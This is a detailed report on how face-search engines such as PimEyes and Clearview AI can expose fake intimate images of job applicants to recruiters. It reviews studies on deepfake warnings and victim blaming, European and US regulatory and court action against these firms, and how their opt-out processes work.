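Searches also tend to happen informally. In Bchex's *Social Media Candidate Screening Survey Report*, 70 percent of respondents admitted to reviewing applicants' social media outside any company process. Bchex sells screening services and gives neither a date nor a sample size, so the figure is only suggestive. A manager who looks someone up on her phone at home creates no report, and the personnel department may not know about it.

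Applicants in the European Union have a right to be told when an employer collects information about them from other sources, and can ask for a copy of what it holds. These rights help if the employer has kept a record and is honest about it. An applicant who gets back her CV and some interview notes cannot tell whether the employer collected anything else.

Acquisti and Fong gave their invented applicants unique names and used paid accounts to see which employers looked them up, but could identify only 121 out of more than 4,000. A real applicant with an ordinary name has less information about who looks her up, and PimEyes will not tell her who has searched for her face.

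### Whether people can disregard a video they know is fake

A recruiter who finds the fake of Ines may realise that it isn't real. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested how much it helps to know that a video is fake. In two of its three experiments, American participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. The researchers had used a face-swap program to put another actor's face on the actor playing him. In the third, British participants watched an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

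Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version of the Carter video in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. The table shows the share of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
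|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

Disbelief in the warning does not explain these results. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Participants also rated whether Carter was suitable for a public position, which is close to a hiring question. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher scores mean less suitable, the warned participants averaged 1.45 and the control group 0.13.

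The groups that saw a fake video were small, with 34 to 75 people each. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that participants were judging a fictional man in a made-up story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, and so judged him guilty even if they believed the video was fake.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants watched a video in which a computer-generated witness named a fictional politician as the driver in a hit-and-run accident. A specific warning weakened the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not remove it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation together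 only halved the effect.

It is unclear how far this applies to a sexual picture. A confession or an accusation makes a claim about an event, and a viewer may suspect that the claim is true even if the video is fake. Spearing and colleagues think that withdrawing an accusation also leaves a gap in the story, since somebody must have been driving the car, and people fill it with the only name they have heard. Learning that a nude picture is fake leaves less of a gap, because "somebody made this with an app" explains the whole picture. The same researchers note that, in earlier work on impressions of people, corrections often removed the effect of false information entirely. An employer who learns that the picture is fake, and believes it, may therefore be better at disregarding it than the participants in these experiments were.

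But nobody labels the pictures in face-search results, so the recruiter is more like the participants who had no warning, almost nine in ten of whom relied on the video.

### Blame and sexual stigma

People may also think less of someone in a sexual picture that they know to be fake. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one nude picture of a computer-generated person and was asked to imagine that somebody had downloaded a clothed photo from social media, "undressed" the person with an app, and shared the result on the same platform.

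Participants then rated how far the victim was to blame, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average was about 2.4 for the picture being made and 2.5 for it being shared. Americans blamed victims more than the British did, both for the making (2.58 against 2.26) and for the sharing (2.71 against 2.35). Most participants held the perpetrator responsible, with ratings above 4 out of 5. Still, the victim had only put a photo online, and the answers varied so widely that some people must have rated her blame above the middle of the scale.

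Eaton and colleagues found no significant difference in how much participants blamed women and men, although they had expected women to be blamed more. Men as a group saw less harm to victims than women did. American participants thought that making the picture did less harm to a Black woman (3.78 out of 5) than to an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). A victim who had to explain a fake to an interviewer might therefore get more or less sympathy depending on the interviewer's gender and the victim's race.

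None of these participants was deciding whom to hire, and blaming someone is different from being unwilling to employ them. The participants were also given the facts of the case, which a recruiter would not have.

In some places the judgement is harsher. The women interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* described a society that tends to presume the woman in a sexual deepfake guilty. One said that if a deepfake of a girl spread, everyone would immediately think she was "bad", while people would excuse a boy. Another did not know how she would even begin to explain such a video to her parents, because people don't discuss sex with their elders. A woman in that position may be unable to tell an employer that the picture is fake.

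Evidence on hiring is scarcer. Acquisti and Fong's résumé experiment and those they review varied traits such as religion, caste and sexual orientation, not sexual pictures. Surveys are more relevant. When CareerBuilder asked employers in 2018 what they had found that put them off a candidate, the most common answer, given by 40 percent, was provocative or inappropriate photos, videos or information. The question concerned what candidates had posted themselves, but many employers also look at what others post about them. In an older survey, reported in SHRM's *Lack of Social Media Presence Can Hurt Job Seekers*, 37 percent of employers wanted to see such posts, and 21 percent said they were looking for reasons not to hire.

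People have lost their jobs over real sexual images. In 2012, a school district in Oxnard, California, dismissed a science teacher after students found out that she had appeared in pornographic films before she became a teacher. A state panel upheld the dismissal the following year, reasoning that she could not be an effective teacher while the films remained available online, even though she no longer made them. That reasoning depends on students being able to find the material, so a fake they believed was real could be just as disruptive.

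Reactions probably vary a great deal between employers. Nationally, Acquisti and Fong found no difference in interview invitations between gay and straight applicants, and a modest, statistically insignificant one between Christian and Muslim applicants. But in counties with many Republican voters, 22.58 percent of employers invited the Christian applicant and 6.25 percent invited the Muslim applicant. In Democratic counties the rates were almost equal. Similarly, a sexual picture might make no difference to most software firms but end an application to a religious school.

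### Whether awareness of deepfakes will make such pictures harmless

An optimist can argue that once everyone knows software can make a fake nude of anybody, a nude picture on a forum will prove nothing and employers will ignore it. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment gives this some support. A general warning that said only that deepfakes exist did not make participants more likely to call the video a fake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 on a scale from −3 to 3. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) also reaches an optimistic conclusion about labels, as its title indicates.

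However, 62.5 percent of the participants who had read the general warning moments before still relied on the video to find Carter guilty. A recruiter who knows that deepfakes exist is likely to have that fact less in mind than they did. A fake can also affect viewers who don't believe it. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* cites research in which deepfakes that people found unconvincing still worsened their view of politicians.

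General suspicion also harms people who are telling the truth. Clark and Lewandowsky found that the general warning lowered ratings of guilt for the real video too, from 2.18 to 1.49. Researchers call this advantage for people with something to hide the "liar's dividend". For somebody whose real intimate pictures have leaked, being able to call them fake may be a relief. But if everyone with a sexual picture online says it is fake, an employer has less reason to believe the applicants who are telling the truth.

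The optimist also assumes that employers reject people only because of what they believe. A cautious employer may avoid an applicant over a picture that is probably fake. Suppose the employer thinks there is a chance *p* that the picture is real, and that hiring the person in a real one would cost the firm an amount *L*. Let *q* be the chance that customers, parents or colleagues come across the picture, and *C* the cost of the resulting trouble, whether or not it is fake. If the applicant is worth *d* more to the firm than the next-best candidate, an employer who cares only about money will reject her when

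$$pL + qC > d$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that *d* is $500 and that *L* and *C* are each $20,000. If the employer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the picture is real, the first term alone is $1,000, and she loses the job. If awareness of deepfakes cuts that chance to 1 percent, the first term falls to $200. But a 2 percent chance that customers see the picture adds $400, and the total of $600 exceeds *d*, so she still loses the job. With these lower probabilities, she would get the job if she were $1,000 better than her nearest rival. The picture therefore does the most damage when many people apply, because the employer can choose someone almost as good.

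Awareness reduces *p*, but it reduces *C* only once customers and parents are as sceptical as the employer. The simplest remedy would be to ask the applicant about the picture. But the recruiter would then have to discuss a naked picture with a stranger and admit to a search that the engine's terms forbid and European law probably forbids too. Choosing the other candidate is easier and needs no explanation. Not every employer reasons like this, and some would think it shameful to punish someone for being a victim.

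Fakes would stop affecting hiring if most applicants had one, because employers could no longer avoid them by choosing someone else. But the RMIT survey found that only 7 percent of adults were affected, even though it counted threats and unpublished images, so employers still have plenty of other applicants to choose from.

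## What regulators and courts have done about face-search firms

A recruiter can find the fake of Ines by face only if a company has collected the picture, computed a template of her face and stored it. Companies do this without asking her, which is illegal in the European Union and in Illinois. Regulators in four EU countries have fined Clearview AI a total of €90.5 million for it, and the data protection authority in Hamburg has concluded that PimEyes also breaks the law. But Clearview does not seem to have paid any of those fines, and PimEyes still sells searches. A 2022 settlement in Illinois has most clearly limited who can search, because it closed Clearview to nearly all private customers.

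### Face templates as protected data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives face templates special protection, with some exceptions. The exception for explicit consent is no use to a face-search engine, which has no contact with most of the people it indexes. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" also fits poorly, because someone who posts a photo has not published a face template, and the target of a fake has not published the fake. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, people who post their own photos on social media have not consented to being in a face-recognition database, and the GDPR offers no legal basis for building one by untargeted scraping.

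Under the GDPR, regulators can order a company to delete data. They can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The law also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

Illinois relies more on private lawsuits. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires notice and written consent, and anyone whose rights under the Act a company has violated can sue without waiting for a regulator, according to IAPP's *ACLU files class action vs Clearview AI under biometric privacy law*. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook settled claims under the Act for $650 million, Google for $100 million and TikTok for $92 million.

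Potential damages have since shrunk. In April 2026, a federal appeals court held that a 2024 amendment to BIPA, which allows one recovery per person instead of one per scan, also applies to cases that were already pending, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). This matters for face search because an engine may scan many photos of the same person. If an engine negligently made templates from 100 photos of each of 10,000 Illinois residents, the damages would be $10 million counted per person, compared with $1 billion counted per scan.

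### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

The EU's AI Act bans marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties took effect six months later. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A firm with a turnover of €5 million would therefore face a fine of at most €350,000 under the AI Act, compared with €20 million under the GDPR.

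Köver describes the ban as tailor-made for PimEyes, but adds that the German regulator would first have to decide whether it applies. The Commission's guidelines set out four conditions, and the ban covers only practices that meet all of them.

| Condition | How PimEyes appears to meet it | What the company could object |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | PimEyes uses face-recognition software and sells searches to people in the EU | It was on the market before the ban |
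| The system creates or expands a face-recognition database | It matches an uploaded face against a stored index, which it says it updates 50 million times a day | It stores "photographic indexes" and not biometric data |
| AI tools fill the database by untargeted scraping | Its crawler collects the faces of anyone it comes across | Each search concerns one face, and a crawler need not use AI |
| The pictures come from the internet or security cameras | They come from the open web | None |

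The first objection fails because the ban covers use as well as marketing. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's Federal Network Agency, explains that "use" covers any moment after a system has reached the market. The second objection is weak because the Commission's definition of a face-recognition database covers any database that lets a computer compare a face with the stored ones and find likely matches, even if it also has other purposes. The definition does not require names or any particular kind of measurement.

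The third condition is the hardest to settle, because one paragraph of the guidelines seems to favour PimEyes. In it, the Commission describes an AI system that takes a picture of a person and searches the internet for the same face as targeted scraping, which the ban does not cover. The Commission also doubts whether the matches would form a database. The law firm Freshfields therefore lists targeted image searches among the practices outside the ban.

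That description fits what a PimEyes user does, but not how the engine works. When a user uploads a photo, PimEyes searches an index that its crawler has already filled with strangers' faces. In the Commission's example of untargeted scraping, evidently modelled on Clearview, a company likewise scrapes faces, converts them into numbers, and compares them with a picture that a user uploads later. Under the guidelines, untargeted scraping remains banned even when a system combines it with targeted searches. The paragraph about picture searches therefore makes most sense for a tool that starts with one face and only then searches for it online.

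The objection that an ordinary crawler falls outside the EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping has some merit. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not apply if no AI system is involved in the scraping, and an ordinary crawler just follows links and saves files. A company could try to separate the two steps by downloading pictures with simple software and running face recognition on them afterwards. However, the Act refers to AI systems that create or expand a database "through" scraping, which can cover the whole process. The Commission also warns against reading "untargeted" in a way that lets companies avoid the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

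Even under a strict interpretation, the scraping ban would not apply to the existing index of a company that stopped adding faces before February 2025, although the GDPR still would. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a possible legal gap in its analysis of the ban. An index that is no longer updated would gradually become less useful for finding new pictures, but it could keep returning an old fake for years.

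In December 2026, the EU also banned software that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) asks who is supposed to enforce that ban, a question just as pressing for face search.

### Europe's fines against Clearview

Five European regulators fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024 for building its database from photos on public websites, including social media.

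| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU regulators' main reasons were similar. They found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the data, had processed biometric data without meeting the conditions of Article 9, and had not respected people's rights to see their data and have it deleted. The Italian regulator also found that Clearview was not transparent, used people's pictures for a purpose they had not been collected for, and broke the rules on how long it may keep data. It banned further collection and ordered the company to erase the data of people in Italy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

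Clearview could hardly have paid all these fines even if it had wanted to. A retired judge who mediated a US lawsuit against the company attested that it could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. Clearview is based in New York, and a European regulator can collect a fine by force only if the company has assets within the regulator's reach. The British fine is still under appeal.

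In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its executives. Prosecutors will decide whether to bring charges, although PPC Land describes the complaint itself as criminal charges. A criminal case might put more pressure on Clearview than another fine, because executives of the New York company may ignore a fine but still want to travel to Europe.

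### The British test case

The dispute in Britain is about whether the country's data protection law applies to Clearview. In 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined the company and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal found that the ICO had no power to do either. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the law could apply to companies abroad such as Clearview, but decided that it did not cover Clearview's activity because the company was serving foreign police and security agencies.

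A higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed this in October 2025. In their ruling, Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, reached three conclusions:

- The exemption for activities "outside the scope of Union law" covers matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. A private company does not qualify merely because its clients do such work.
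- Monitoring people's behaviour does not require anyone to watch them. A company can do it by collecting, sorting and storing data automatically so that it or someone else can use the data later.
- The law also reaches a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else.

The second and third conclusions could also matter for public engines. PimEyes stores data about people's faces so that its customers can look them up, though it doesn't follow anybody in particular. If storing data for this purpose counts as monitoring, or as related to it, British law applies to a face-search company wherever it is based.

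The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing starting on 19 October 2026, and a judgment was still awaited in early December. The case concerns the territorial reach of the UK and EU GDPR, as Crane (2026) notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*.

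*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three issues in the appeal, using arguments submitted by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. Privacy International argues that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if it does monitor behaviour itself, since the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. The first question is also the most important one for PimEyes, because the third concerns only companies that work for governments.

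Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Such an order may be hard to follow, since a face template does not record where a person lives. A company told to delete British residents' data might have to guess who they are from the web pages where it found their photos, or delete far more than the regulator asked for. This difficulty could also be a reason not to build such a database.

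In Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*, Clearview calls the ICO's earlier appeal "completely unprincipled". If the company loses in Britain, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified. More than four years after the ICO issued them, the courts have considered only whether it had the power to do so. Clearview is also fighting an appeal in Canada.

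### The American settlements

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Illinois in May 2020. Its co-plaintiffs included the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation and a local group that supports sex workers (ACLU, *Complaint*, 2020). Both groups work with people who may have particular reason to fear that a face search will bring up sexual pictures of them.

The settlement of May 2022 permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois biometric law. Clearview also had to set up an opt-out for Illinois residents. Its customers once included private firms, such as the department store Macy's, that wanted to identify people in security footage. Since the settlement, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, as Hamilton (2026) writes in *In re: Clearview AI*,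 a federal appeals court's opinion on a later case.

Private employers in the United States therefore can't use Clearview to look up applicants. Its database still contains the fakes it has indexed, and is probably several times larger than that of any public engine. Clearview had good reason to obey an American court because it had an office in New York, customers in Illinois and investors to consider.

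A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in Clearview's database, has achieved less. The plaintiffs first asked for a large cash payment, which Clearview could not afford. They then settled for the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at its January 2024 valuation. The class would be paid if Clearview sold shares to the public or came under new ownership, or a court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval or sell the stake. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

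Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Critics said the deal tied the victims' compensation to the success of the business that had harmed them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states called the deal unfair because it did not stop Clearview from using class members' data. The states wanted at least a nationwide opt-out.

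On 13 July 2026, the appeals court vacated the settlement because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get a single share. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying the class in equity or with leaving Clearview's business as it was. They considered the nationwide claim speculative, since Clearview had collected pictures that were already public, and noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The case has gone back to the lower court.

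The opinion shows how much a person's legal claim depends on where they live. A woman in Illinois has a strong claim to fixed damages under a state statute, while a woman in Ohio has at most an untested argument that Clearview enriched itself unjustly. The judges left it to legislators to weigh the dangers of such databases against their use in solving crimes. Clearview has extended its opt-out to some other states, including California and Virginia, when new laws required it, and has stopped doing business in others.

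### PimEyes and the Hamburg complaint

PimEyes has had far less trouble from regulators, though anybody can use it. On 31 July 2020 Matthias Marx, now a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, complained about it to Hamburg's data protection authority. He had asked the company to give him access to his data and delete it. noyb took on his case the following year.

By August 2022, the authority was telling noyb that a decision would be impossible to enforce. It also doubted that Poland, where PimEyes had claimed to be based, was responsible, because nobody could confirm that the company had any office in the EU. noyb sent it details from the Polish company register in October 2023. A year later, the authority said it would look for new ways forward and asked for documents from 2020, which Marx could not immediately find.

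The authority closed the case on 7 November 2025. It considered PimEyes' conduct illegal and found that the company should have answered Marx's requests, but it only sent an "information letter". According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority's reason was that PimEyes is based in Dubai and does not respond to enquiries. In April 2026, Marx sued the authority with support from noyb and the CCC.

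Marx's lawsuit concerns whether a regulator that has found a company's conduct illegal may take no further action. He is not asking the court to shut PimEyes down. If he wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint and probably take some effective measure, but the index would remain online in the meantime.

A second German regulator, the Federal Network Agency, could act under the AI Act. Germany had not yet named an authority to enforce the Act's scraping ban when it took effect, and the agency took on the job about 18 months later, in summer 2026. It can demand information and documents from PimEyes and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. By October it had received one complaint about the company. It told Köver that it doesn't comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may already be investigating. The Hamburg case remains important because data protection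 authorities usually matter more than the Network Agency for companies that use AI, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*.

In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about PimEyes in November 2022. The ICO does not appear to have announced any action against the company since.

Five Illinois residents sued six companies and three individuals in 2023, accusing them of negligently violating the state's biometric privacy law (Madison Record, *Illinois residents allege facial image search engine violates BIPA*, 2023). The companies included two Polish firms, the Dubai company EMEA Robotics and the payment firm Transaction Cloud, and the individuals included PimEyes' director, Giorgi Gobronidze. The suit has not led to any widely reported judgment. In 2024 the Cook County State's Attorney, the chief prosecutor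 in Chicago, published a warning that a user could photograph someone in a courthouse and identify them with PimEyes.

### Whether the user alone is responsible

Gobronidze's best-known defence is that "the human is the stalker, not the search engine", as the German news site netzpolitik.org translated it in the headline of a 2022 interview. On this view, PimEyes is a tool like any other, and anyone who misuses it should be held personally responsible.

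He has a point about individual searches. A man who uses PimEyes to find his former girlfriend's new workplace, or an employer who uses it to search for an applicant, chose to do so against the company's terms.

But the user had no part in building the index. By the time anyone uploads a photo of Ines, PimEyes has already decided to crawl the forum, compute a template of the face in the fake and store it. Under the GDPR, whoever determines why and how data is processed is responsible for the processing, and for the index that is PimEyes. PimEyes would have needed a legal basis for that processing even if nobody had ever searched for her. The Upper Tribunal's third conclusion also weakens the defence, because it extends the law to companies whose processing is related to somebody else's monitoring.

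If only users were responsible, many victims would also have nobody to pursue, because they can't find out who searched for them. An individual user could try to rely on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities. By contrast, a regulator already knows the company's name and what it does.

### Why a foreign address protects a company

The GDPR applies to a company that directs its service at people in the EU, wherever the company is based. *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), published on the CCC's website, concludes from this that it makes no difference whether PimEyes is based in the Seychelles or elsewhere. Location doesn't change whether the law applies, but it can affect enforcement, because a regulator needs something it can seize or someone it can compel.

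Regulators find it harder to act against a face-search firm that moves. If a company has its main office in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads the case. While PimEyes claimed to be Polish, the Hamburg authority could expect Warsaw to lead, but after PimEyes left Poland, no authority was in the lead. Officials must also check whether the company is really at each new address and send their letters again. During the five years of the Hamburg proceedings, PimEyes claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. noyb says the authority apparently never checked these claims.

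The last obstacle, collecting the fine, remains even if the company never moves. A fine is an order by a public authority, and courts in other countries generally don't collect it for that authority unless a treaty or local law provides for it. Clearview has kept its headquarters in New York, and its location is well known, but the EU fines still seem to be unpaid. Frequent moves probably delay the authorities, but a fine is so hard to collect because the company has no assets or staff in the EU.

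Relocation is also cheap for a business as small as PimEyes, which has no shops or warehouses to move. It needs software, storage and a way to take payments, and none of these has to be in the country where the company is registered.

The Hamburg authority did not test whether an order against PimEyes would work. Its caution is partly understandable, since its staff have many other complaints to handle and an order that nobody obeys can make a regulator look weak. But a formal ban or fine might have been useful even if PimEyes ignored it because, unlike an information letter, it would have given banks, payment firms and hosting companies a reason to stop working with the company.

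### Three proposed ways to reach PimEyes

noyb and Marx's lawyer have suggested that the authority could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or take measures against its director. The three differ in how much they would do for someone whose fake is in the index.

Freezing funds would work only if there is money in the EU to freeze. PimEyes sells subscriptions to Germans, but a payment firm may quickly move their payments out of the EU. If 1,000 German customers each paid €32.90 a month and the payment firm transferred the money to Dubai every week, a single freeze would catch about €7,600 of the monthly €32,900. Stopping the payments permanently would do more damage, since PimEyes would lose the full amount every month. The Illinois plaintiffs seem to have recognized the payment firm's importance when they sued it along with PimEyes. Neither freezing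 funds nor stopping payments would remove any picture from the index, though, unless PimEyes gave in or closed.

An order to delete data would be the most direct help. The GDPR lets regulators issue orders to companies that process data on someone else's behalf, including many hosting firms. If the index is on servers in the EU, a regulator could force the host to erase it, along with every template of Ines. But Hamburg does not seem to have established where the servers are. PimEyes could also keep a copy elsewhere and be running again within days or weeks. The authority would probably have to act against several providers at once, without warning PimEyes first.

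Because Georgia is outside the EU, a fine against Gobronidze personally might be as hard to collect as one against the company, and the authority would also have to show that he is personally responsible for the processing. A criminal case, like the one noyb wants against Clearview's executives in Austria, could at least make travel to the EU risky for him. He can't change his identity by registering somewhere else, as a company can, but he could sell PimEyes, which has changed hands before.

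Acting against both payment firms and hosts is probably the most promising approach, because those companies have more to lose than PimEyes and can't easily ignore a regulator. But PimEyes's customers could switch to other engines. FaceCheck.ID took payment only in cryptocurrency when Biometric Update examined it in 2024, so cutting off card payments would hardly affect it.

The Federal Network Agency might also try to remove PimEyes from the German market. That would stop law-abiding recruiters in Germany from using it, but a recruiter elsewhere could still find a fake intimate image of a German woman if the company kept her face template. Clearview's departure from some American states raises the same problem. Deleting templates would protect people in the index much more than restricting where a company sells.

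### Governments that want the same searches

Some governments that are supposed to restrain face search also want their police to use it. Köver reports that the German government is looking for a way around the scraping ban. The CCC argues that years of inaction have made companies like PimEyes seem so normal that the government now models its own biometric search legislation on them.

The ban makes no exception for police, although the AI Act does allow them to use live face recognition in public places under strict conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks legislators left out an exception on purpose, so that nobody could use law enforcement as an excuse to build such a database. It also notes that police might get round the ban by using an older database that is no longer growing, or one that a company created outside the EU, though it is unsure whether European law would allow the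 second.

Based on the Commission's paragraph on picture searches, a government could also argue that police who start from one suspect's photo are carrying out a targeted search. But as with PimEyes, comparing that photo with faces on the web in a reasonable time requires somebody to have collected and measured those faces beforehand, including those of people nobody suspects. If courts accept that starting from one photo makes a search targeted, public engines will make the same argument.

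There are serious reasons to want these searches. The American trial judge who approved the Clearview settlement noted that the company's database had helped to solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. The same software can find victims of abuse. But police can have such a tool without the public having it too. Under the ACLU settlement, Clearview now works for government agencies, and employers cannot buy searches from it.

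Government interests may still make regulators slower to act against public engines, though there is no direct evidence of this in the PimEyes case. Hamburg's authority said the reason was its difficulty in enforcing a decision, and the Network Agency has given no reason. Officials can also be identified through these engines. Blackburn's 2025 letter to PimEyes concerned people using it to identify American immigration officers, who have as little control over the index as Ines does.

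## Opting out of face-search engines, and using them to find one's own images

While regulators are slow to act, a person whose face is in a face-search index can ask the company to stop returning it. This opt-out changes only that engine's results, and the picture stays on its original page. PimEyes requires applicants to submit a copy of an identity document.

### Why an opt-out needs a record of the face

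Suppose an engine handles an opt-out request by deleting every picture in its index that matches the applicant's photo, and then deletes the photo. The fake image is still on the forum. On its next visit, the crawler downloads the page again, and the engine computes a new face template and adds it to the index because it has no record that this face should be excluded.

To keep a person's images from reappearing in its results after an opt-out, a face-search company has to keep some record. It can keep a list of web addresses to skip, but that fails as soon as somebody reposts the picture elsewhere. It can instead keep a template of the person's face and compare it with whatever the crawler collects. This also catches reposts, but the company then holds a biometric record of someone who wanted it to hold none. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers (companies that collect and sell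 information about people who are not their customers), describes the same need for brokers that honour opt-outs to keep "state", meaning a record that stops them from collecting the person's information again.

If the engine keeps a template, it can apply two thresholds. With *q* as the searcher's photo, *o* as the opt-out photo and *F* and SIM as before, it shows an indexed face *x* only if

$$\mathrm{SIM}(F(q),F(x)) \ge T_{\text{show}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{SIM}(F(o),F(x)) < T_{\text{hide}}$$

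A low threshold for hiding faces would also hide pictures of strangers. At one false match per million comparisons, a single opt-out would hide about 10,000 of these pictures in an index of 10 billion. A company therefore has good reason to set the threshold high, but a high threshold can miss fakes, which often resemble the target less closely than her real photos do. In the earlier example with three-number templates, the fake scored 0.62 against the woman's portrait. If the engine shows faces that score above 0.5 and hides only those above 0.7, opting out with that portrait would hide her staff photo but not the fake.

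A woman searching for fakes of herself would get better results by submitting the photo that the maker altered, because a nudified copy has almost the same face. A crop of the face in the fake would work too. But she can do either only if she already knows about the fake.

### What PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and Clearview AI ask for

| | PimEyes | FaceCheck.ID | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant submits | Photo, identity document, email address | Photo | State of residence, email address, photo |
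| Who can apply | Anyone | Anyone | Residents of six US states |
| Time taken | One to four weeks | Two to four weeks | State privacy laws generally allow 45 days |
| Later photos | Need a new request | Need a new request | Apparently covered in Illinois, unclear elsewhere |

None of the three seems to charge for the request itself. The times for PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID come from FacePrivacy AI's *How to Remove Your Face from PimEyes* and *FaceCheck ID Removal 2026*. FacePrivacy AI sells face removal, so it benefits if the free route looks slow. It also says that PimEyes frequently rejects applications.

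PimEyes has given contradictory instructions about the identity document it asks for in opt-out requests. According to the Cook County State's Attorney, the opt-out instructions told applicants to leave their name visible, while the privacy policy told them to cover everything except the photo. The office advised people to follow the privacy policy. An applicant who leaves her name legible gives the company a link between name and face that its index lacked. The office also recommended sending a screenshot of a selfie, which removes hidden data such as the photo's location, and keeping anything identifying out of the background.

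The same office tested PimEyes' claim that it offered no services in Illinois and blocked data about people there. In late April 2023, its staff used a computer and a phone in Illinois to search for four residents, one of them a private citizen, and found pictures of all four. Excluding a state's residents is hard when their pictures don't show where they live.

Opting out may also stop people from monitoring their own faces. According to *Is PimEyes Safe*, by DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal, people who opt out cannot then use PimEyes on themselves. If so, they also cannot easily check whether the opt-out still works. Gobronidze said in 2022 that opting out did not block searches for a face, so either the rule has changed or DeleteMe means that such searches come back empty.

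FaceCheck.ID labels its removal link a "DMCA Takedown Request", after the American copyright law, although most applicants are presumably not concerned about copyright. According to Biometric Update, the company says it permanently deletes the matching pictures and the photo the applicant uploaded. Deleting the upload is good for privacy, but it leaves nothing to recognise the face by if new pictures appear. This is consistent with FacePrivacy AI's statement that the request covers only pictures already in the index.

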